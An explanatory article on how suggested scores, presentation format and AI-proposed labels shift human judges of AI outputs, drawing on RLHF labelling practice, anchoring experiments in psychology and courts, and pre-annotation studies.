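# How examples and presentation format influence human judges of AI outputs

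## Who judges AI outputs and what their judgments decide

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to read the systems' outputs and record verdicts, which the companies use in training, safety testing and release decisions. A person who does this work is a judge, and a model that does it is an automated judge. A judge's verdict depends on the output and, in part, on whatever else the judge sees with it.

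Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and it replies with a correct but rather dry paragraph. Three judges score that same paragraph. The first reads it by itself and gives it 5 out of 7. The second reads it next to a rambling answer that never states a number of days, and gives it 6. The third reads it alone, but under a note suggesting a score of 3, and gives it 4. These scores are invented, but all three situations are common when people judge AI outputs.

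The suggested 3 is an anchor, a value or label that a judge sees before judging and that shifts the judgment towards it. Presentation format is how the output appears, whether alone or in a pair, first or second, plain or full of bold type. Judges may also see exemplars, which are sample answers or concrete cases that show what good or bad looks like. How much these influences matter depends on how the verdict is used, which differs between three kinds of job.

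### Preference labelling

In preference labelling, a judge compares two answers to the same question and records which is better. The procedure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, is typical. Participants saw a query with Response A and Response B side by side, then picked one of five options from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. They could add a note explaining their choice.

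According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), large AI companies employ full-time teams to judge outputs, while ordinary users also supply labels, with much less quality control, when a chatbot offers them two answers and asks which they prefer. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a public dataset, MultiPref, in which 227 judges labeled 10,461 pairs of answers. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers. About 26% of the labels were ties, and *ResponseRank* left these out of training. A nudge just strong enough to change a judge's label from "about the same" to "slightly better" therefore adds a label to the training data that would otherwise have been excluded.

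Training on such labels goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps. Judges rank outputs against some criterion. Where several judges ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model, which can give a score to any output at all, including ones no person has read. Finally, training adjusts the chatbot so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly.)

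The Bradley–Terry model connects the labels to the scores. It gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B as

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative gap gives one close to 0. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the chance that A wins a comparison is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the gap matters.

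Fitting a reward model runs this calculation backwards. The developer knows how often A won and looks for scores that make those results likely. The formula has no term for how the answers looked on the screen. If bold headings alone lift A's share of wins from 73% to 82%, the fitted gap rises from 1 to 1.5, and the extra half point counts as quality.

### Red-team grading

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, and someone then has to grade the responses. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the first author labelled 1,040 responses that an automated attack had drawn from language models. The author saw the request, the full response and a written criterion, but no one else's verdict, and recorded whether the attack had succeeded. For grave requests, such as those about weapons or malware, a response counted as a success if the model agreed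 and offered steps towards the goal, even if those steps would not fully work. For milder requests, such as those for insults, the content had to be something that could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke was a failure. The author also recorded a failure when a model agreed to a bomb-making request but gave a recipe for a sauce.

Other teams have judges rate how harmful a response is. The judges in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used a five-point scale with a short definition for each point. The midpoint was "noticeable harm, but manageable with some effort or adjustment". In the first phase, 17 judges produced 47,408 ratings of 2,904 responses, about 16 per response, without knowing which model had written each one.

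Recording each attack as a success or failure yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got harmful output, which lets developers and outsiders compare how safe models are. A severity grade helps more in deciding what to fix first and whether a weakness should delay a release. Sixteen ratings per response is a lot for either purpose. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called human evaluators "really hard to recruit", and other practitioners found it hard to classify a response when only some fragments met the criterion for harm. When one tired person grades such a response, the choice between a 3 and a 4 may have little basis.

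### Panels that compare or approve models

Panels are small groups of judges whose combined verdict decides a question about a whole model, or about a test that will be used on many models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used three non-experts to check whether a round of training had improved a model, by comparing its answers from before and after. Each judge saw the user's prompt and two anonymous responses in random order, and the majority label was the result.

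A panel's judgments can also serve as the correct answers for testing reward models. For *EditScore* (2025), a project on AI image editing, experts worked in pairs, discussed five candidate images and agreed on a ranking. The team converted the rankings into 3,072 preference pairs and now scores reward models by how often they pick the image the experts preferred.

Approval work is looser in form. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes specialists who try out a model directly and fill in structured surveys, which inform the company's assessment of what the model can do. Separate outside assessors review the methods and evidence behind the company's own tests and point out gaps. The resulting survey answers and recommendations are one input to decisions about safeguards or release. Much of what these people see is decided before they start. OpenAI's *Advancing red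 teaming with people and AI* lists the scope of testing, the choice of members, the models they can access and the format of their final reports among the key parts of a red-teaming campaign.

### Random error and systematic shifts

Judges disagree with themselves as well as with one another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where the first verdict had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that nearly a third of verdicts can change even when nothing on the screen does. Any effect of presentation has to be distinguished from this inconsistency.

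Instability of this kind does limited damage if it is random, because high and low scores partly cancel out when averaged. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. If individual scores on a 100-point scale are typically off by about 20 points, the average of 25 judges is off by about 4, and the average of 400 by about 1. But if all 400 judges saw the same suggested score and it raised each of their scores by 10 points, the average would be about 10 points too high, and its small margin of error would still make it look accurate.

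Researchers often report a shift like this as a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). It is written as d, or as g when corrected for small samples. If judges' scores shift up by 10 points and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5, and the average swayed judge gives a higher score than about 69% of unswayed judges.

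Judges can agree closely even when their judgments are all shifted in the same direction. In the *EditScore* project, a single pair of experts matched the majority of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time. That is good evidence against carelessness, but it could not reveal a bias the whole pool shared.

Some evidence suggests that errors in real annotation data lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Judges who contradicted themselves less than the median judge gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. In the small samples typical of this work, dropping the most inconsistent judges flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, an effect that purely random error would not produce. The more consistent judges' higher ratings may have a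 mundane explanation, since a judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction. The finding also doesn't show which group rated harm correctly, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering judges this way would produce better reward models.

### Preferences made in the asking

Averaging judgments helps when each judge has a settled view and reports it with some noise. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people generally have settled views. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them.

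Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) started much of this work with an experiment on gambles, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. If people carried a fixed value for each bet, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

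Carelessness can't explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference and occasionally made a mistake in choosing or pricing. No combination of error rates fitted the data. The closest fit required the two kinds of mismatch to be equally common, but students chose the safe bet and priced the risky one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider, and 11 still reversed at least some of the time.

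They suggested that the two questions give people different starting points. Someone naming a price starts with the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. One participant said that his valuation of the risky bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". Slovic reports that sceptical economists repeatedly tried to eliminate the reversals and eventually succeeded in market-like settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People labelling chatbot answers rarely work under those conditions.

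Judgments of AI outputs can also be inconsistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores for single answers and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers. In 14.2% of 500 comparisons, the answer with the higher score lost the pairwise choice. Ghafouri and colleagues found a judge who had rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This judge probably had no opinion of the greeting.

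In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then had to justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and many praised the answer they had rejected. They may still have had preferences, since some of the justifications fitted the original choice and people tend to trust what a page tells them about their own clicks.

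Preferences that people form for a single decision may also be short-lived, even though the labels recording them stay in the dataset. Simon et al. (2008) found that shifts in preference that arose while people were making a decision had faded within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one answer is plainly better, people probably do have a stable preference and report it. Labels should be most arbitrary when the answers are close or the question depends on values. Bansal and colleagues did find that judges saw the answers as closer in quality in pairs that received conflicting verdicts.

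### When a changed verdict is a mistake

A judge who changes a verdict after seeing something new may be right to do so. In the rice example, the rambling rival answer might mention that rice left out for hours before going into the fridge can make people ill. If the judge then realises that the dry paragraph left this out and lowers its score to 4, the new score is better informed. It would not be if the judge had lowered it because the rival used a larger font. Added material informs a judge when it is relevant to how good the output is. It biases the judge when it changes the verdict without being relevant, or changes it more than it should.

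Suggested scores are harder to classify. Leaning towards a suggestion is sensible when its source is usually right, because a judge who ignored it would make more mistakes. Researchers can separate sensible reliance from error by attaching random or deliberately wrong scores and checking whether judges still move towards them. Without such a test, a study can show that suggestions influence judges, but not that this influence is an error.

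Real interfaces often combine material that informs judges with material that may sway them. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), judges of a search assistant saw the user's query, the candidate answers, reference notes, and an analysis of what the user wanted. The notes let judges check facts. The analysis could clarify an ambiguous query, but because it came from the model being trained, it could also lead judges to grade the answer by the model's own interpretation of the query. A side-by-side comparison also gives judges more information, but *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* calls it "far too simple" to conclude that this makes it the more reliable way to judge.

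What counts as a mistake also depends on the judge's role. Coyne distinguishes three. A judge may stand in for the designers, and then a verdict is wrong if the designers would have decided otherwise. A judge may instead supply evidence, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive, and then a verdict is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. In the third role, the judges are a representative group with authority of their own, whose decision the developer has agreed to respect, so there is no outside answer against which their decision could be wrong. A suggested score that influenced them would still be a problem, because whoever chose the score would have partly made the decision.

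## Anchoring in the laboratory and the courtroom

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the pull of an initial value on a later judgment. They asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of anchoring in court, describes how participants first spun a wheel of fortune, which stopped at 10 for some and at 65 for others. They said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

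Most later experiments use the same two steps, a comparison followed by an estimate. The anchoring index expresses the result as a fraction of the distance between the two anchors:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Here, the estimates differed by nearly 4 points for every 10 points between the anchors on the wheel. The index doesn't measure how accurate the estimates were or which anchor had the larger effect. Comparing the effects of the two anchors would require a third group that saw no number.

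The wheel told participants nothing about Africa, so any movement towards its number was an error.

### Why estimates move towards the anchor

Suppose a judge is grading the harmfulness of a chatbot's response from 1 to 5, and the screen shows that someone else gave it a 4. Psychologists have proposed several ways the 4 could raise the judge's own grade.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A judge who starts at a grade of 4 and finds it too high moves down until a grade seems acceptable. If both 2 and 3 seem acceptable, the judge stops at 3, whereas a judge who started from 1 would stop at 2. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested a similar explanation for how people price bets.

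Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective accessibility instead. The judge asks whether 4 could be right and looks for parts of the response that would justify it. This makes the dangerous steps come to mind more easily than the missing ones when the judge picks a grade.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued for a third account, scale distortion, in which an anchor changes how people use the response scale, so that the same opinion comes out as a different number. If they are right, the judge's written comments should be as good as ever, whereas under selective accessibility the comments should lean the same way as the grade.

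Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the first account by writing it as a formula. A person moves away from the anchor in steps of size s, one every p seconds, and stops after n steps. After t seconds the estimate has moved by

s × min(⌊t/p⌋, n),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With steps of 100 km every 2 seconds and a limit of five steps, the estimate has moved 200 km after 4 seconds and 500 km after 10. People who have to answer early should therefore end up closer to the anchor.

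Time pressure did not measurably strengthen anchoring in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and half of them had only two minutes for a list of 30. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones. The gap was 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference well within chance. In another experiment, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions after seeing what the instructions called another participant's answer. A seven-second limit cut the average response time from about 10 seconds to about 4 but left the anchoring unchanged. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02.

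The theory could still hold if adjustment takes only a fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues find this implausible because people can report their adjustment steps when asked. They would rather drop the assumption that adjustment runs in one direction, and suggest that people move back and forth before settling on an estimate.

Selective accessibility has also lost support. Its best evidence from the law comes from an experiment in which legal professionals first rolled dice to produce a prosecutor's demand and then sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory. After a high roll, they recognised the incriminating words much faster. However, Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, citing later work that includes several failures to replicate a key result. Replications have also failed to support the related claim that numbers can anchor people who never consciously see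 them. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an open-science group's record of replications, lists a 2021 paper with two large, close replications, neither of which found any effect.

The evidence on scale distortion is contradictory. Englich cites research on personal injury cases in which a larger claim raised both the award and the judged probability that the defendant had caused the injuries, which looks like a change of belief. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, cite some of the same research as finding that larger claims did not change how severe people thought the harm was, which fits scale distortion. They suspect that each theory explains only some cases of anchoring. To predict what will happen on a grading screen, it is probably safer to ask when anchoring occurs than to pick a theory of why.

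### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes, about half of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was g = 0.825, large enough that the average person who saw the high anchor gives a larger estimate than about 80% of those who saw the low one. The effect stayed large after they corrected for extensive publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

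The results varied widely, though. I², the usual measure of this variation, was 94%, which means that nearly all the variation came from real differences between studies rather than sampling chance. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the result in any one setting.

Schley and Weingarten found reduced or even null anchoring effects for incidental anchors, which are numbers present in the surroundings that participants aren't asked to consider. Effects were also weaker when the anchor was random, when participants had incentives, and when the anchor measured something other than the quantity being estimated. In an experiment that Englich describes, for example, suggested heights for the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin influenced estimates of its width less than estimates of its height.

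*50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same paper, adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people that varied such conditions directly. Knowledge of the subject again affected anchoring, as did using anchors from another dimension, but incentives did not. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that more extreme anchors and a heavier mental load strengthened the effect.

Incidental numbers occasionally have a striking effect. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes an experiment in which court judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada set a fine for a nightclub that had broken noise rules. On identical facts, they fined "Club 11,866" much more than "Club 58". Compared with the broader record, this result looks like an exception, or at least like one that shouldn't be expected every time.

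Much of the laboratory work concerns facts that have a right answer, such as river lengths, but scoring the quality of a chatbot's reply is closer to naming a price. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for things. Anchors had a moderate effect, smaller than early studies in that field reported.

### Numbers in court

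Courts are a useful comparison because a sentence or an award of damages reduces a long, messy description to a single number, much as a severity grade does. Court judges differ widely even without anchors. Englich reports that experienced judges who read an identical rape case reached decisions ranging from acquittal to a sentence of five and a half years.

Bystranowski and colleagues gathered 93 effect sizes from 29 studies of legal decisions. The studies had 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students. The average effect was d = 0.58 when studies compared a group that saw an anchor with a control group that saw none, and 0.91 when they compared a high anchor with a low one. The second comparison should give a larger effect because two anchors can push answers in opposite directions. Bystranowski and colleagues add that people in a control group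 may come up with their own anchors, which spreads out their answers and makes d smaller.

Both figures are probably too high. The team found signs of publication bias and estimated that the averages would fall to 0.40 and 0.62 if the missing studies were included. Such corrections are unreliable when the true effect differs between studies, as it does here, so the corrected values are better read as a sign that the effect may be smaller than reported than as precise estimates.

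The team also looked for conditions that change the size of the effect, but the results are tentative. Anchors influenced professionals slightly less than lay people in both designs (0.49 against 0.64 with a control group, 0.84 against 0.94 without), but neither difference was statistically significant. Anchors relevant to the case tended to have more influence than irrelevant ones. The difference was tiny with a control group (0.59 against 0.52). Without one, the parties' demands and estimates had an effect of 1.08, against 0.72 for irrelevant numbers.

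The clearest contrast was in civil cases, where the sum a plaintiff claimed had an effect of 0.82 and a defendant's counteroffer had an effect of 0.24, although the second figure is based on only four effect sizes. Very high anchors seemed to have less effect than moderate ones, which conflicts with the general finding that extreme anchors are stronger. Perhaps extreme anchors lose their effect when they become absurd, but the legal data include too few effect sizes for high anchors to settle this (five in one design and seven in the other).

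### Sentencing by dice

A plaintiff's claim may contain real information about the harm, so Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave legal professionals numbers that should have no bearing on a sentence. In their first study, a journalist asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year for some participants, and three years for others. The number influenced the sentences that the 42 participants gave (d = 0.83).

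The second study used a shoplifting case, in which a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The 39 participants were practising court judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read the case file, the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. They were told explicitly that the demand was a random number. Participants rated it as too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences (d = 0.71).

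Some of the earlier participants may not have believed the instructions, so in the third study 52 participants produced the number themselves by rolling a pair of dice. The dice were loaded to give three or nine, and the participants wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The number still influenced their sentences (d = 0.80). A chart in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* shows average sentences of about 5 after the low roll and about 8 after the high one, labelled as years although the study used months. Those rounded figures give an anchoring index of around 0.5.

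The people who rolled the dice were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal cases, though popular retellings often describe them as seasoned court judges. Asked afterwards, 79% said that the dice had no relevance to their sentence. Englich suggests that the other 21% may simply have noticed their own bias, so their answer does not necessarily mean they thought dice should decide sentences.

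The samples were small, and in the study with the most experienced participants the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero. No direct replication of the dice experiment seems to have appeared in the twenty years since. Other work on irrelevant demands, much of it by the same research group, provides some indirect support. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Court judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. That is an index of 8/22, or 0.36, the same as for the wheel.

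Other findings fit less well with the claim that any number can serve as an anchor. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite a 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich as showing that relevant demands anchored people and irrelevant ones did not. Bystranowski and colleagues list an experiment from Glöckner and Englich's paper with d = 1.49 for relevant demands and 0.74 for irrelevant ones, with 44 people in each comparison. The two accounts disagree about whether irrelevant demands had any effect, but in both, relevant demands had a much larger effect.

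Imhoff and Nickolaus also object to asking participants whether the demand is too high or too low, because real court judges don't have to do that. They point to an experiment in which a heckler in the courtroom shouted for a specific sentence, and anchoring could disappear if participants didn't have to evaluate the number. Across the legal studies, however, this comparison step made no reliable difference. The average anchoring effect with the step was almost the same as without it in the control-group design, and somewhat larger in the other design.

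In Englich's research, experts in criminal law were about as easily swayed by an anchor as other court judges, but felt much more certain of their sentences. Their certainty was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them.

### Two demands in sequence

In German courts, the prosecution demands a sentence first and the defence speaks last, an order that Englich argues hurts the defendant. In one experiment, lawyers playing the defence recommended longer sentences after a prosecutor had asked for 34 months than after a demand for 12. None of them said they had meant to accommodate the prosecutor. A second group, of court judges and prosecutors, then saw the prosecutor's demand together with one of these recommendations. Their sentences also moved towards the prosecutor's figure, mostly through the influence of the defence's recommendation.

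Speaking first does not necessarily give a side more influence. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this by giving 475 law students a detailed manslaughter case with one demand from each side. They fixed both demands in advance and varied the order. All figures below are in months.

| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first (standard deviation) | Average sentence, defence first (standard deviation) |
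|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 (14.1) | 87.9 (21.1) |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 (26.7) | 102.6 (26.3) |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 (30.9) | 85.8 (28.4) |

The order of the demands made no difference, and both affected the sentence by similar amounts. An extra 10 months in the prosecution's demand added about 3 months to the sentence, and an extra 10 months in the defence's added nearly 4.

The demands in the first and third rows have the same midpoint, 90 months, and led to similar average sentences, but the standard deviation was much larger when the demands were far apart. If every student had compromised between the two demands, it should have stayed the same. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that the average only looked like a compromise because some students followed the high demand and others the low one.

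The students could turn back to the first demand at any time, which may have hidden an effect of order, although court judges can consult their notes too. The experimenters also fixed the defence's demand, so the study couldn't detect the prosecutor's influence on the defence, which is what Englich worries about most. These demands didn't come from dice rolls, so the students may simply have been giving sensible weight to the views of two informed lawyers.

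### Which numbers on a grading screen should matter

None of these experiments involved people judging AI outputs, so applying their results to that task is an inference. That inference is easier to defend for some numbers than for others.

A suggested grade next to the box where the judge enters a grade has nearly all the features associated with strong anchoring. It refers to the same response, uses the same scale, and is hard to avoid seeing. If the judge has to click "agree" or "change", the interface also reproduces the comparison step. AI suggestions and earlier judges' scores both fit this description, and annotation researchers have measured the influence of AI suggestions directly. A severity rating proposed by the red-teamer who submitted the finding resembles a plaintiff's claim, because it comes from someone who knows the case and may want a high number.

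If the wheel's index of 0.36 carried over to a five-point scale, changing the suggestion from 2 to 4 would raise the average grade by about 0.7. That could easily change whether a finding counts as urgent. The short scale would limit the effect of absurd suggestions but probably wouldn't prevent anchoring, since the legal studies found clear effects on closed scales too.

Numbers that just happen to be on the screen are at the other end. Judges have no reason to compare a grade with a progress counter showing item 47 of 200, a response's ID or the time of day. A dose in milligrams inside the response may be excellent evidence of harm, but it is on the wrong dimension to anchor a grade from 1 to 5. Given the nightclub experiment, such numbers may still matter sometimes, but a company with limited time should look at suggested grades first.

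The score a judge has just given to the previous response falls somewhere between, because it is on the right scale and fresh in mind but belongs to a different case. The legal studies suggest that similarity might matter here, because an award in another case is a legitimate guide only when the cases are similar.

The way judges respond may matter as much as the anchor. In two of the experiments by Röseler and colleagues, people did not type a number. In one, 290 people marked the distance between cities on a slider, with the anchor shown on the line. Higher anchors led to lower estimates, the reverse of the usual effect. In the other, 60 people chose which of two numbers was the count of the letter b in a grid, after a hint such as "more than 15" or no hint at all. The hint had no detectable effect, but the study had planned for 100 participants and could have missed a modest one. The hints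 in both experiments also indicated which way to adjust, which may have helped people move away from the anchor, although the river experiment used the same kind of hint and found strong anchoring. Findings about typed numbers therefore may not apply to sliders or to choices between two answers.

Working conditions probably matter too. A judge near the end of a long queue, with a complicated rubric to remember, resembles the participants under mental load, whose estimates the anchor shifted more. Knowledge of the subject should help, but Englich's results with confident experts suggest that a judge's sense of being unaffected is weak evidence that they are.

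Showing judges two earlier grades doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If judges respond like the law students, seeing a 1 and a 5 could produce the same average as seeing two 3s but much more disagreement, and someone reading the results might mistake that disagreement for a sign that the response was hard to grade. A company also can't easily identify and exclude the judges most prone to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues based the conclusion of *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* on more than 50,000 estimates. In the slider experiment, how far a person moved from the anchor on one pair of cities correlated only weakly with how far they moved on another (about 0.1 on average).

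## Suggested labels and earlier scores shown to annotators

A company can label thousands of items cheaply by having a model propose labels and asking people to approve or correct them, a practice known as pre-annotation. The proposed label can anchor people's judgments, as a suggested grade can, but it may also be correct.

### An experiment with GPT-4's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared labelling with and without AI suggestions in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators read an excerpt and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for an influence on the speaker's health decisions or "Mistrust or Skepticism" for doubts about the vaccine. The labels leave plenty of room for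 interpretation, and agreement between people in a preliminary round was low to medium.

Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one. A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed under the excerpt after the words "Suggested tags". A third group saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form.

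For each excerpt, Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the five people had also applied. They usually counted a label as the group's choice if at least three of the five ticked it, but they also tried stricter rules.

| People who had to tick the label | Share of GPT-4's labels applied, no suggestions | Share applied, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
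| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Pre-highlighted labels had the strongest effect on unanimity, with 38% of them ticked by all five people.

The annotators who saw suggested labels still seem to have read the excerpts. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each one, compared with 54 in the control group, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple test questions about as often as the control group. They also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

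The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for health decisions, with 4 cases. Among people who saw GPT-4's list, it had 19, as many as "Getting back to normal". Someone planning a vaccination campaign from the GPT-4 group's labels might put much more effort into publishing statistics.

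These annotators were crowdworkers labelling human speech, so the figures may not apply to specialists grading a chatbot's answers. But the experiment shows that people can read the material, pass the test questions, feel more confident and still end up much closer to the model's suggested labels.

### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

Labels that people have approved often become the answer key for testing models. If the model being tested also suggested the labels, its score will rise even though the model hasn't improved.

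The usual score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that appear in the answer key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies the label "Reducing barriers" to 20 excerpts. People working without suggestions apply it to 10, and 6 of those are among the model's 20. The model's precision is 6/20 or 0.3, its recall is 6/10 or 0.6, and its F1 is 0.4. A new group then sees the model's 20 suggestions, approves 15 and adds one excerpt of its own. Precision becomes 15/20 and recall 15/16, so F1 rises to 0.83 even though the model's labels haven't changed.

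Similarly, in the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For "Health Education & Support" it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Meta's Llama 3.1, which Schroeder and colleagues tested in the same way, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A company that saw only the higher scores would think either model was nearly ready to label by itself.

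*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied this problem in the answer keys used to score parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of sentences. Researchers often built these keys by correcting a parser's output. Berzak and colleagues made three keys for the same 360 sentences and scored two parsers, Turbo and RBG, against each. Each score is the percentage of words for which the parser got both the grammatical link and its type right.

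| How people made the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it from scratch, then had someone review it | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the first answer key, but each looked clearly better when the key had started as its own output. Each also scored slightly higher against a key based on the other parser's output, presumably because the two parsers had some tendencies in common. Language models may have the same problem. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, better than either model's labels matched those of unassisted people. Taking suggestions from one model and testing another should therefore reduce the inflation in scores but not remove it.

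### Why agreement rises as well

Close agreement between annotators can hide a bias that they all share, and a suggestion shown to all of them can create one.

Suppose each of five people has a 60% chance of ticking a borderline label without a suggestion. The chance that all five tick it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Now suppose they all see the label suggested, and each person accepts the suggestion half the time and otherwise judges as before. Each person's chance of ticking it rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The chance that all five tick it rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though nobody understands the excerpt any better. The starting probabilities are invented, but the increase is about as large as the one in the experiment.

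The same thing happens with a bad suggestion. Without a suggestion, a label that each person would tick only 20% of the time wins a majority of five in about 6% of cases. If the label is suggested and people accept suggestions half the time, it wins in about 68%. Adding more annotators makes this worse, because a bigger group more reliably approves any label that most people have been nudged into ticking. High agreement then no longer shows that people reached the same conclusion independently.

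### Learning or deference

A defender of pre-annotation could reply that the unassisted labels were the bad ones. An annotator who has about a minute to check an excerpt against 20 labels will miss some, and a suggestion may point out something that is really there. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, human annotators overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian, and a language model caught it. (The annotators there saw the model's labels only after making a first judgment.)

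This is a serious objection, and Schroeder and colleagues' experiment can't resolve it. The task has no agreed answer key, and none of GPT-4's suggestions was deliberately wrong, so the data don't show whether an annotator who accepted a suggestion had noticed something new in the excerpt or just trusted the list. Some of the 15 extra cases of "Basing decisions on data" could be real instances that the annotators would otherwise have missed, while others could reflect GPT-4's broader reading of the label, which the annotators would not have chosen themselves.

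Comparing the people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those who saw Llama's might show whether the suggestions taught people the task or people deferred to them. If people learned the task, the two groups should give similar labels even where the models disagreed, whereas if they deferred, each group should follow its own model. The main results compare each group only with the model whose suggestions it saw, and the F1 figures are compatible with either explanation.

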